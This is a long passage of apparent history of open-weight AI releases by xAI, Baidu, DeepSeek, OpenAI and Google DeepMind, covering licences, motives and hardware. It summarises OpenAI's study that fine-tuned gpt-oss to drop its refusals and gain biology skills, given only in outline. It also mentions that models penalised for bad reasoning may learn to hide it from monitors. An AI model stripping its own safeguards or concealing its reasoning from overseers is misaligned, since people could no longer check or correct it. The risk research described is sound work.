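Grok-1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion weights. Its network contains several sub-networks, and a routing component picks a few of them for each token. The model uses about a quarter of its weights, or 79 billion, for any one token, which saves computing. All of them must stay in memory, though, because the next token may need different ones. In *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, Willison (2024) put the download at 318 gigabytes and thought the model would need about 320 gigabytes of graphics memory, far more than a hobbyist has.

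xAI released Grok-1 under the Apache 2.0 licence, so companies could use it freely. But it published only the base model from the end of the main training in October 2023. Like the first LLaMA, this model continued text rather than holding a conversation. xAI did not release the fine-tuned version that subscribers used or the training code, and it described the training data only as "a large amount of text data". Grok-1 therefore only partly counts as a same-model release.

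### The promise to open each model after its successor

xAI kept its next models closed. When it launched Grok 3 in February 2025, Futurism called Musk's position hypocritical, since he had made four legal filings against OpenAI in 2024 and xAI had opened only its first model.

At the Grok 3 launch, Musk said xAI would open the previous version of Grok "when the next version is fully out", according to The Independent's *Elon Musk unveils xAI’s Grok 3*. He said Grok 2 would follow once Grok 3 was "mature and stable", probably within a few months. This rule left xAI to judge when a model was stable. Six months later, in August 2025, Musk announced that Grok 2.5, "our best model last year", was open and that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*. xAI had already replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 in July.

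| Model | First launch | Weights published | Delay | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | March 2024 | 4 months | Apache 2.0 |
| Grok 2.5 | August 2024, as Grok 2 | August 2025 | 12 months | xAI's own, with conditions |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Not by early December 2026 | More than 21 months | None |

In February 2026, when Grok 3 was due to be opened, Musk renewed his promise by answering "Yes" to a question on X. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) described this as fulfilling the earlier pledge, but xAI published no weights. On 30 April, during the trial of Musk's case against OpenAI, an opposing lawyer asked whether xAI had opened its advanced versions of Grok. "No, but it will," Musk testified, according to Lopatto and Robertson.

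By early December 2026, the promised release of Grok 3 was about ten months overdue. xAI, which had become part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, had discontinued Grok 3 and was selling Grok 4.7. It had not said why Grok 3 stayed closed. Grok 3 does not fit the simple commercial theory that a developer publishes a model once it stops earning money from it.

xAI kept some of its other promises. It's FOSS's *X (Formerly Twitter) is Possibly Going Open Source* lists the code that ranks posts on X, published in January 2026 and updated in May as promised, and the code of Grok Build, a programming agent, published in July. Grok Build's code came out after a researcher found that the tool was uploading users' whole projects to the company's servers. These releases let outsiders inspect what the software does, but they contain none of the weights of the models behind it.

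### The terms on Grok 2.5

When xAI released the weights, The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reported that the licence made research and non-commercial use free, required commercial users to follow xAI's guidelines, and barred anyone from using the model to develop or train other large models. Deccan Chronicle reported that the AI engineer Tim Kellogg called some of the terms anti-competitive.

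The version of the licence that xAI (2025) dated 4 November has some stranger clauses:

- xAI can revoke it, and a user who breaks the terms must delete every copy.
- It ends if the user joins a lawsuit against anyone claiming that the model infringes a copyright or patent, so an author who sued xAI over its training data would lose the right to study the model.
- One section forbids using the model's outputs to train rival models, while another states that the agreement puts no restrictions on outputs.

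The ban on training other models resembles one that Meta put on Llama 2 and later dropped. xAI's ban is awkward because Musk admitted in 2026 that the company had partly distilled Grok from OpenAI's models.

### What a year-old model is worth

xAI has retired the hosted version of Grok 2.5, so researchers need the weights to repeat an experiment on it. The weights also let them look inside a chatbot that the public really used, which Grok-1's base model did not.

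In late 2023, after a test placed Grok on the political left, Musk said xAI would move it closer to neutral. The best way to study such a change is to compare one model before and after fine-tuning, but nobody outside xAI can do this for Grok-1 or Grok 2. The company published only the base version of Grok-1 and, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2*, only the fine-tuned version of Grok 2.

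The hardware requirements also keep most people from running Grok 2. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* gives the size as 268 billion weights. At two bytes each, they would take up about 536 gigabytes, close to the 500 that xAI states on its download page, *Grok 2*. xAI's instructions call for compressing the weights to one byte each on loading and spreading them over eight processors with more than 40 gigabytes of memory apiece. A copy of the download page from August 2026 shows 7,813 downloads in a month and seven fine-tuned versions. None of the commercial hosts connected to the site offered the model, though 92 people had asked for one to do so.

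Competitors could study the architecture, but by August 2025 they had stronger free models to study. Beebom named the Chinese models Qwen 3, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 as the leaders. xAI gave up little by publishing Grok 2.5, and it could then say that it shared its models, in the same month that OpenAI released gpt-oss. Jiang's *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China* presented the release as a challenge to China's lead in free models. A year earlier, the head of Baidu, one of China's largest AI companies, had been telling customers to avoid such models.

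### Robin Li's case for closed models

Robin Li, Baidu's co-founder and chief executive, argued for closed models more fully than almost any other head of an AI company. Baidu had opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to testers in March 2023 and charged a monthly fee for the version that ran on its best model, Ernie 4.0.

In a talk to staff that Chinese media reported in April 2024, Li's first argument was that a closed model earns revenue, which pays for the computing and engineers that the next model needs. Li also rejected the comparison with open-source software such as Linux, which improves because thousands of programmers send in corrections. People who download a model get a mass of numbers and cannot improve the original in the same way.

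At Baidu's developer conference that month, Li predicted that open models would fall further and further behind. He said a company wanting a small, cheap model would do better to derive one from a large closed model than to adapt an open one. In July, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, he called open-source models an "IQ tax", Chinese slang for money people waste because they don't know better.

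Li's argument about efficiency was the most interesting one. A company that runs an open model on its own machines pays for them all day, even when few people are using it. Baidu spread the load of many customers over the same machines and, Li said, kept them more than 90% busy. If a machine costs C an hour and can produce Q tokens an hour at full load, and u is the share of that capacity in use, each token costs

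C / (uQ)

A customer whose own machine is 10% busy pays nine times as much per token as a host whose machine is 90% busy, for the same model on the same hardware.

The arithmetic is right, but it is an argument for shared hosting over private machines, whether or not the weights are public. Any cloud company can download an open model and serve it to thousands of customers at once. Li's case for closed models therefore depended on their being better, and in 2024 they usually were.

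### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund, published the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI had released the full version of its own reasoning model, o1, only the month before, and it hid most of o1's working from users. DeepSeek reported these results and prices:

| | R1 | OpenAI's o1 |
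|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a mathematics competition | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| MMLU, the multiple-choice exam | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| Price per million tokens of output | $2.19 | $60 |

DeepSeek also explained how it had trained the model. It gave an earlier model, V3, problems whose answers a program could check, had it attempt each one many times, and rewarded the correct attempts. The training scores each attempt against the others in its group:

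A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r is the attempt's reward and A is how strongly the training encourages that attempt. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is about +1.7 for each right attempt and about −0.6 for each wrong one. A rare success on a hard problem therefore counts for more than a routine success on an easy one. The method also needs less computing because it does not use the second large network that such training often uses to judge the attempts.

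DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of V3 cost about $6 million at an assumed hardware rental price. The estimate left out earlier experiments, staff and the purchase of hardware, but many people took R1 as proof that a leading model costs that amount. Investors were alarmed, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion.

R1's licence hurt closed competitors at least as much as its test scores did. DeepSeek chose the permissive MIT licence and expressly allowed people to train other models on R1's outputs. OpenAI forbade this for its own models, and xAI would later forbid it for Grok 2.5. DeepSeek also published six smaller models that it had made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs. R1 has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are used for each token, so few people could run it at home, but within weeks several of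 China's largest cloud companies were selling access to it.

Baidu was one of them, adding DeepSeek's models to its cloud platform in early February and then to its search engine. Tencent added R1 to search in its messaging app, Weixin. Baidu itself now offered customers an open model that was close to the best, running on shared machines, which undermined most of Li's argument. Moonshot AI, which had built its business on a closed chatbot, published the weights of Kimi K2 in July, and even OpenAI began to reconsider its policy.

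### Baidu's change of course

On 13 February 2025, Baidu said that Ernie Bot would be free from 1 April. The next day, it said that it would open-source its next family of models, Ernie 4.5, from 30 June.

Li explained the decision on an earnings call four days later, saying Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that opening the best models helps people adopt them, because curious users try a model they can get freely. He was unusually direct in crediting a competitor for the reversal. DeepMind and Meta never said that a competitor or a leak had changed their minds. Li did not revisit his earlier claim that open models would fall behind, and in April he was still publicly criticising DeepSeek's models as slow and prone to making things up.

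The stated reason also omits that Baidu had little left to protect. It had just given up its subscription income, and its cloud customers could choose R1 over Ernie. A closed Ernie 4.5 would have competed with free models that developers already knew. This explanation is an inference, but it accounts for the timing better than a sudden belief in openness does.

Baidu launched Ernie 4.5 as a hosted model on 16 March and published weights on 30 June, exactly when it had said it would. The release consisted of ten models, a base and a fine-tuned version of each of these five:

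| Total weights | Weights used per token | Input |
|---|---|---|
| 424 billion | 47 billion | Text, images and video |
| 300 billion | 47 billion | Text |
| 28 billion | 3 billion | Text, images and video |
| 21 billion | 3 billion | Text |
| 0.3 billion | All | Text |

Baidu released all of them under Apache 2.0, with tools for fine-tuning and running them but without the training data. It reported that its 300-billion-parameter model beat DeepSeek's V3 on 22 of 28 tests when the base versions were compared, with less than half as many parameters. V3 was six months old by then, and Baidu chose the tests. The smaller models were perhaps more useful, since the smallest could run on a phone.

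Baidu reversed its policy, but not a decision about Ernie 4.5 itself, because it had promised before the launch that it would open the model. The models that Li had defended keeping closed in 2024, above all Ernie 4.0, stayed closed, as did X1, the reasoning model launched alongside Ernie 4.5. By the standards of the earlier cases, this was a sibling release, since Baidu opened a related model rather than the ones Li had defended keeping closed.

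Baidu's release was much more useful to outsiders than xAI's. It came three and a half months after the models launched, rather than a year, its licence let competitors build on them, and researchers got both the base and the fine-tuned versions. The companies also had different reasons to publish. xAI had replaced Grok 2 and could sell subscriptions to a better model. Baidu still wanted people to use the models it was publishing, because it needed developers to choose Ernie over DeepSeek and Qwen and could earn money from cloud computing if they did.

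In November 2025 Baidu presented its next flagship, Ernie 5.0, a model with about 2.4 trillion weights that handles text, images, audio and video, but offered it only through its chatbot and cloud service. The same week, it published another small Ernie 4.5 model under Apache 2.0. Nine months after Li had praised the opening of a company's best models, Baidu was keeping its newest model closed and its older family open, roughly as Musk had promised to do with Grok.

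## OpenAI's return to open weights with gpt-oss, 2025

OpenAI finished publishing GPT-2 in November 2019 and released no other language model's weights until 5 August 2025. That day it released two models called gpt-oss, under the same permissive licence that Baidu had used for Ernie 4.5 five weeks earlier. In the years between, OpenAI sold hosted access to GPT-3 and its successors. It still withheld the weights of GPT-3 and its best reasoning models in 2025, so gpt-oss was a release of related models rather than the withheld ones. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has since made public some of the messages its leaders sent one another about open models in 2022, which were blunter than the company's announcements.

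### Why OpenAI sold access to GPT-3

OpenAI opened its API, powered by GPT-3, in June 2020. In the announcement, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. First, paying customers would help fund its research, safety and policy work. Second, it argued that models of this size were so expensive to run that few besides large companies could use the weights, whereas a small firm could afford an API. Third, it could respond to misuse of an API. Hosted release felt "inherently safer" to OpenAI because it could not adjust access to an open model that turned out to have harmful uses.

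Hosting GPT-3 let OpenAI restrict how it was used. Customers had to pass a review before launching a product, and the reviewers asked how open-ended the application was and who would use it. They worried most about applications that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. OpenAI also promised to cut off anyone who used GPT-3 for harassment, spam or fake grassroots campaigns. It had feared similar misuse of GPT-2 but could not stop it once the full model was public.

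The argument about size no longer held after February 2023, when Meta introduced the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a smaller model that was just as good. The other two reasons did not depend on hardware.

Microsoft's exclusive licence to GPT-3, obtained in September 2020, gave OpenAI another commercial reason to keep the model closed. Microsoft had received a copy for its own products, and its licence would have been worth very little if OpenAI had then published the weights. Musk complained publicly that the licence was the opposite of open. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* includes a text message from that October in which Altman replied that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind without "many billions of dollars" and that Microsoft seemed the best way to get them with the least compromise.

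OpenAI repeated its 2020 reasons in March 2024, when a US government agency asked for comments on open-weight models. OpenAI (2024) reported that it had by then worked with Microsoft to find and disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. It could not have done this if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines. This is good evidence that a host can notice and remove attackers, but it does not show how much the removal hindered them, since they could switch to another company's model.

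The 2024 comment was also friendlier to open weights than OpenAI's reputation suggested. The company noted that it had published CLIP, which matches images with text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech. It wrote that the best American AI industry would include both open and hosted models. It also said anyone assessing an open release should test versions of the model that attackers might make by fine-tuning it. OpenAI ran such tests on gpt-oss the following year.

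### Altman's email to the board

On 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT launched, Altman emailed OpenAI's board about open-source strategy. He proposed creating and releasing a language model with roughly GPT-3's abilities that could run on consumer hardware, and he wanted to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". Stability AI had released the image generator Stable Diffusion that summer. Altman expected such a release to "discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and to leave newcomers with less chance of raising money.

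Willison (2026) published this passage in July and traced it to evidence in Musk's lawsuit. The Verge's list of trial exhibits, last updated on 1 May, does not include the email, so it is hard to tell what else Altman wrote in it or how the board answered.

Other messages from 2022 show that Altman's colleagues were also thinking about Stability. Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* reproduces an exchange between Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer. Sutskever worried that OpenAI was treating open source as a side show and "not going far enough to really hurt stability". Murati wanted to bring OpenAI's technology to the growing number of developers, and saw reduced competition as one of the long-term benefits. But she objected to rushing something out within weeks in response to Stability's plan to open a similar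 model, writing that this was "not in line at all with my motivations".

Altman did not cite safety in the email as a reason to release a weak open model, and making it harder for new companies to raise money would have helped OpenAI whether or not their models were dangerous. OpenAI might still have thought strong open models were dangerous and seen a weak model of its own as an easy way to discourage others from publishing them. The passage is only one paragraph long, and the board may well have discussed safety when it met. Even so, the email shows that Altman was willing to publish a model about as capable as GPT-3 little more than two years after OpenAI had called hosted access to GPT-3 inherently safer.

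OpenAI never carried out the plan. In 2025 it described gpt-oss as its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, which rules out a release in 2022 or 2023. Meta published its LLaMA paper less than five months after the email, and the leak soon gave hobbyists almost exactly the model Altman had proposed.

OpenAI's reason for dropping the idea is unknown, but it may have been financial. OpenAI had begun negotiating a $10 billion investment with Microsoft that summer, and according to a filing by Musk's lawyers, Microsoft wanted to see $100 million in revenue first. A free model as good as GPT-3 would have competed with the API that was supposed to earn that revenue. Musk's lawyers were arguing that OpenAI had sold out, so their account of the pressure may be slanted. Another possible reason is that ChatGPT, launched that November, took up everyone's time.

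### "The wrong side of history"

In early 2025, during a question-and-answer session on Reddit, someone asked Altman whether OpenAI would release model weights. He said the company was discussing it, and that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history here" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that "not everyone at OpenAI shares this view" and that it was not the company's highest priority, as Willison recorded.

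Many people have quoted the first half of that answer without the second. Altman was giving a personal opinion about an internal disagreement and made no promises. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) appeared on 1 February, twelve days after DeepSeek published R1, and its headline linked the remark to the "DeepSeek shock".

DeepSeek certainly influenced another decision that Altman announced in the same session. Asked whether OpenAI would let users read its models' reasoning, as DeepSeek had with R1, Altman said it would soon show a much more detailed version, with "credit to r1 for updating us", according to Sherrer's eWeek report on the session. Altman did not credit R1 in his answer about weights.

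On 31 March, Altman announced that OpenAI would publish an open-weight language model with reasoning abilities "in the coming months". Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* (2025) reported that the company would first consult developers about how to make it useful. OpenAI made this commitment about two months after the remark on Reddit, so its priorities had evidently changed.

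OpenAI then postponed the release, saying it needed to run more safety tests. In *OpenAI delays launch of open-weight model*, a discussion that martinald (2025) opened on 12 July, one commenter called such talk of safety tests a marketing scheme. Another pointed out that Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K2, a strong open model, and suspected that OpenAI needed more time to avoid looking mediocre beside it.

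The commenters were guessing, but OpenAI's later safety study provides a little evidence. It compares gpt-oss with Kimi K2, so OpenAI's researchers must have been running safety tests during the delay, after Kimi K2 came out. They had completed one set of outside tests before then and did not repeat it. The commercial explanation is still possible, because the company could have been improving the model at the same time.

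### The two models and their terms

OpenAI released a larger and a smaller model on 5 August. Like Grok-1, both are mixture-of-experts models, so they use only some of their sub-networks to process each token.

| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 117 billion | 21 billion |
| Weights used per token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Sub-networks in each layer | 128, of which 4 are active | 32, of which 4 are active |
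| Memory needed | 80 gigabytes | 16 gigabytes |
| Paid OpenAI model with similar results | o4-mini | o3-mini |

The figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025). The larger model is fast for its size because it uses only about 4% of its weights for any one token, compared with a quarter for Grok-1. It also takes up unusually little memory. At the common precision of 16 bits per weight, its 117 billion weights would fill 234 gigabytes and need three high-end processors. OpenAI trained the models to work with most weights stored in about four bits, so the larger one fits on a single processor. In 2022, Altman had wanted a model for consumer hardware. The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, runs on a good laptop and is much more capable than GPT-3.

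Most of the comparisons with o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller paid reasoning models at the time, were close. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b did better than o4-mini on questions about health and on competition mathematics. It also wrote that the model "matches or exceeds" o4-mini on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, which was generous. The Decoder gives the ratings as 2,622 for gpt-oss-120b and 2,719 for o4-mini. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a player who is 97 points ahead should win with a probability of

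1 / (1 + 10^(−97/400)) ≈ 0.64

So o4-mini would be expected to win almost two times in three. The gap was wider on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. The two open models scored 60% and 62%, against 69% for o4-mini. Both also made up facts more often than OpenAI's larger models, as small models often do because they can store less knowledge. The two open models handle only text.

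OpenAI released both models under the Apache 2.0 licence with a usage policy, and published the code for running them and the tool that divides text into tokens. Both models show their full reasoning, and OpenAI did not train them to make that reasoning look acceptable. Its researchers think that a model penalized for bad reasoning may learn to hide it, and they hoped outsiders would use gpt-oss to study how to detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. OpenAI advised developers not to show the reasoning to ordinary users, since it can contain false or harmful material.

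OpenAI did not release the training data or training code for gpt-oss. It described the data only as mostly English text with an emphasis on science, programming and general knowledge. It also did not publish base versions of the models, although xAI had done so with Grok-1 and Baidu with Ernie 4.5. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, noted that OpenAI was still keeping its most valuable intellectual property secret. OpenAI said it had trained gpt-oss with techniques drawn from o3 and other internal systems, so competitors could study the resulting models but would have to work out the techniques themselves.

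### Stated and inferred reasons for the change

OpenAI gave several reasons for the release, and customer demand was the most specific. When he announced the model in March, Altman looked forward to seeing how large companies and governments would use it "where they prefer to run a model themselves", as quoted in LatestLY's *OpenAI To Launch Next Powerful Open-Weight Language Model Since GPT-2*. Before the launch, OpenAI tested gpt-oss with partners including the telecoms company Orange and AI Sweden, a national research centre. Some were interested in running it on their own premises for data security.

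However, those customers had been asking for models they could run themselves since at least the release of Llama 2, and OpenAI had left them to Meta. Their demand made an open model worth making, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI made one in 2025.

OpenAI also described its open models as a complement to its paid ones. It did not offer gpt-oss through its own API at launch, so it earned nothing directly from the models' users. But it made the models compatible with that API and told developers who wanted image input or built-in tools that the paid models remained the best option. A business could start with gpt-oss and later move its harder tasks to a paid model without rebuilding its software. OpenAI gave up some revenue from o4-mini, but only briefly, because it launched GPT-5 two days after releasing gpt-oss. xAI had likewise published Grok-1 shortly before announcing a better model.

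The third reason was political. OpenAI wrote that open models made in the United States would help spread "democratic AI rails" and help people in poorer countries who could not afford proprietary models. The strongest free models that summer were Chinese, though OpenAI did not name China.

Most observers thought DeepSeek was the real cause. Altman made his remark within two weeks of R1's release and his announcement ten weeks after it, and he admitted that R1 had changed his mind about showing reasoning. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that the causes were broader and included businesses' demand for more flexible and transparent models. The 2022 email also shows that Altman had wanted to publish a model long before OpenAI had to worry about DeepSeek.

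These accounts are compatible. OpenAI had a commercial case for an open model in 2022 but did not act on it. By February 2025 the case was stronger, because developers who wanted an open reasoning model were building on R1 and might get used to doing without OpenAI. R1 also left OpenAI with less to lose, since it could no longer charge much for abilities that DeepSeek was giving away. DeepSeek probably explains the timing, and customer demand explains the kind of model OpenAI built. Robin Li of Baidu explicitly credited DeepSeek for his company's change of policy, but Altman did not.

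Pressure from Washington is a weaker explanation, because OpenAI announced its model almost four months before a White House plan of July 2025 urged American companies to publish open models. OpenAI's language about democratic AI fitted the plan well, and politics may have influenced how the company presented the release and perhaps its determination to finish it. But little suggests that the government prompted the release.

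### Testing what an attacker could make of the model

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI researchers trained it to stop refusing harmful requests, trained it on dangerous subject matter, and measured how capable it became. Developers had usually assessed an open model by counting how often it refused such requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that this tests the model as released, not the one an attacker could make from it. Anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, and a skilled attacker can also train the model in a dangerous subject. The researchers did not publish the altered models and described the procedure only in outline.

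The researchers imagined an attacker with machine learning expertise, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a model this good from scratch, since an attacker who could do that would not need gpt-oss. Most real attackers would probably have got less out of the model than the researchers did, because the researchers used OpenAI's best training methods.

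The study covered biology and cybersecurity, two of the three areas in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities. The researchers left out the third, AI that improves itself, because gpt-oss was too far below the danger level for some extra training to bring it there.

Wallace and colleagues first asked about absolute risk, meaning whether the altered model would reach the level that the framework calls High. In biology, a model is High if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. No single test score marks that level, so the researchers compared the altered model with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. A model weaker than o3 should be below High too.

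The other was the marginal risk, or how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already download. If S is the altered model's score on a test and S₀ is the best score among open models that are already public, the added capability is

S − S₀

A model can have a high absolute risk but a low marginal risk. The first dangerous open model would be high on both measures, but the tenth equally dangerous one would add almost no further risk.

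| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Large on several tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Little or none |
| Compared with o3 | Worse on most of OpenAI's tests, about equal on an outside group's | No better on any test |
| Compared with other open models | Usually the best, often narrowly | Not measured |
| Compared with human experts | Better on some written tests, worse at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Failed every simulated network unless it had hints |

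OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss added at most slightly to the biological capabilities already available to the public, and it says this finding helped it decide to release the weights. It made a similar claim about GPT-2 in 2019, with far less evidence.

The biology results were less reassuring than the cybersecurity ones. In outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than a DeepSeek model with web access. The claim that gpt-oss was weaker than o3 therefore depends on which tests one counts. The model may also have been close to the High level, since in July 2025 OpenAI had begun treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

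Some of the study's limitations make gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. The researchers gave gpt-oss extra training but compared it with unaltered versions of other open models. If they had trained DeepSeek's model in the same way, the gap would probably have been smaller, but they lacked the resources to do this for every model.

Other limits could have led OpenAI to underestimate the risk. The training data was small and left out some skills, and the researchers gave the model only simple tools. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and some had a margin of error of several points. More important, people will keep finding better ways to train and use a model whose weights are public. OpenAI's estimate of what a skilled attacker could do with gpt-oss in 2025 may therefore be too low by 2027, and the company cannot withdraw the model.

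The researchers also report that one safeguard, filtering hazardous documents out of gpt-oss's training data, had disappointing results. The filtering roughly halved the amount of some biological material, a reduction OpenAI had not made for o4-mini, but it made no visible difference to gpt-oss's ability in biology. When the researchers compared the two models with their refusals removed, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as one would expect from its general ability.

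OpenAI designed the study, ran most of it and interpreted the results, and it had an interest in releasing the model. But it had three outside groups of experts review the method, and says it adopted many of their suggestions. It also offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new safety problems in gpt-oss after the release. Those findings would come too late to hold the model back, but OpenAI could learn from them for the next one.

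The marginal comparison has the same weakness as OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-2's last stage. OpenAI could call the added risk small because DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba had already published strong models. If every release adds 2 points on some test and real danger begins 20 points above today's best open model, ten releases will reach it, and every developer can truthfully say that its own contribution was minor. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

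### OpenAI's position in 2026

In July 2026 Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open model much stronger than those OpenAI had compared with gpt-oss. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, responded on X with a warning that if open-weight models won out, the result might be "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape", according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

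Ball also called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning they slow the development of AI. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* treats this as a point about money and describes open models as the economic weak spot of the leading laboratories. The reasoning is presumably that these companies borrow and spend heavily on data centres because they expect to profit from the best models. If a free model is nearly as good, competition between hosting companies will push its price down to little more than the cost of running it, and nobody will earn enough to pay for the next generation of models.

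Interconnects notes that Ball personally supports open models, and a post on X is not company policy. Still, he said strikingly little about misuse. In 2020 OpenAI had given both money and safety as reasons for hosted access, but Ball's objection to open models was mostly about money.

OpenAI's formal position was more favourable. On 24 July, Microsoft and other companies issued an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Willison reads as an attempt to prevent government limits on open models. It had 235 signatories, and OpenAI was among those that joined later. A company can consistently defend everyone's right to publish weights while fearing a world where the best models are free. OpenAI itself had published only models weaker than its best, which does not threaten its business as Kimi K3 might.

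OpenAI does not seem to have published a general successor to gpt-oss. Its list of releases from 9 July to 4 November 2026 includes GPT-5.6, several versions of GPT-6, and new image and voice models, but no open-weight language model. Users on its forum were still asking for one in 2026. In *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*, one user asks for a 48-billion-weight model distilled from GPT-5.5. OpenAI tested its own new chip in August 2026 with gpt-oss-120b, which was then a year old, according to the company's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*.

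OpenAI has not explained the gap. It still had commercial reasons to release an open model, because Chinese developers still led in free models and some customers still wanted to run their own. But its safety reasons for caution had become much stronger. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model they had evaluated was well short of High in cybersecurity. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the level above High, in *Path to Astra*. It believed that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

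OpenAI released Astra anyway, with stronger safeguards that depend on OpenAI hosting the model. In 2024 it had acknowledged to the US government that it could not rely on such safeguards for an open-weight model. A new gpt-oss could be far less capable than Astra, but the open model OpenAI released in 2025 matched a paid model only slightly less capable than its best. If OpenAI did that again with the models of late 2026, it would have difficulty passing its own test.

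## AlphaGenome and the biology models still kept closed, 2025–2026

In June 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaGenome, a model that predicts the effects of small changes in DNA. DeepMind offered hosted access immediately and said it planned to release the model later, which it did in January 2026. About two weeks later, DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs described a much stronger successor to AlphaFold 3 but kept it entirely to itself.

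### What AlphaGenome predicts from DNA

About 2% of human DNA codes for proteins. The rest, called non-coding DNA, includes sequences that control when and where genes are active. Many of the mutations that researchers have linked to disease are in non-coding DNA, and it is hard to tell what they do because they don't change the code for any protein.

AlphaGenome takes a stretch of up to a million DNA letters and predicts what laboratory tests would measure along it. Its first layers detect short patterns in the sequence, the next pass information between distant positions, and the last turn the result into predictions (Avsec and Latysheva, *AlphaGenome*, 2025). The predictions cover 5,930 kinds of measurement in human cells, according to Clinical Laboratory International's *DeepMind’s AlphaGenome cracks the code of non-coding DNA with unprecedented precision* (2026). The measurements include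 how much RNA a cell makes from a gene and how it splices that RNA, cutting out some pieces and joining the others.

To judge a mutation, a researcher runs the model on the original sequence and again on the altered one. If f is the model's prediction for one measurement, the simplest estimate of the effect is

effect = f(altered sequence) − f(original sequence)

DeepMind tested AlphaGenome on mutations found in patients with a form of leukaemia. The model predicted that the mutations would create a new binding site for a protein called MYB, which would switch on a nearby cancer gene. The prediction matched a mechanism that researchers had already found through experiments.

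In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGenome matched or beat the best earlier models on 25 of 26 tasks that involved judging mutations, and lost to a specialised splicing model on the other. Its predictions were not always highly accurate, even on tasks where it beat earlier models. Google DeepMind's download page, *Access AlphaGenome on Hugging Face*, lists a rank correlation of 0.49 between predicted and measured effects on one test of how mutations change a gene's activity, where 1 would be perfect. The previous best model had reached about 0.39. AlphaGenome also struggles with switches more than 100,000 DNA letters away from the gene they control. Ben Lehner of the Wellcome Sanger Institute called it "far from perfect" and blamed the small, poorly standardised datasets available in biology.

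### A release announced in advance

At the June launch, scientists could use AlphaGenome only through an API and only for non-commercial research. DeepMind wrote that it was "planning to release the model in the future", which would let scientists fine-tune it on their own data. It gave no date and no reason for the wait. By January, more than 3,000 scientists had used the API, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind open-sources AlphaGenome medical research model* (2026). DeepMind released the code and weights on 28 January 2026, the day *Nature* published the paper. It also released the training data, apart from one dataset whose licence did not allow it.

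DeepMind had planned to release AlphaGenome and had never refused to, so the release was not a reversal. It is also not evidence that the company had come to see the model as safer or less valuable. By contrast, DeepMind promised AlphaFold 3's weights only after scientists protested, which shows that pressure could influence its release decisions.

An early announcement also gives laboratories less reason to spend months rebuilding the model, as several did with AlphaFold 3. But a promise without a date is weak. Musk made a similar promise about Grok 3, and xAI missed even his rough deadline. DeepMind's promise was more credible because the company had a paper on the way to a journal and a reputation among biologists to protect.

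The 2024 protest may have influenced how DeepMind released AlphaGenome. The company posted a preprint first and published the journal paper only when it released the model, much as Johnson had proposed for AlphaFold 3. DeepMind has not said it was responding to the criticism.

### Free for research, paid for companies

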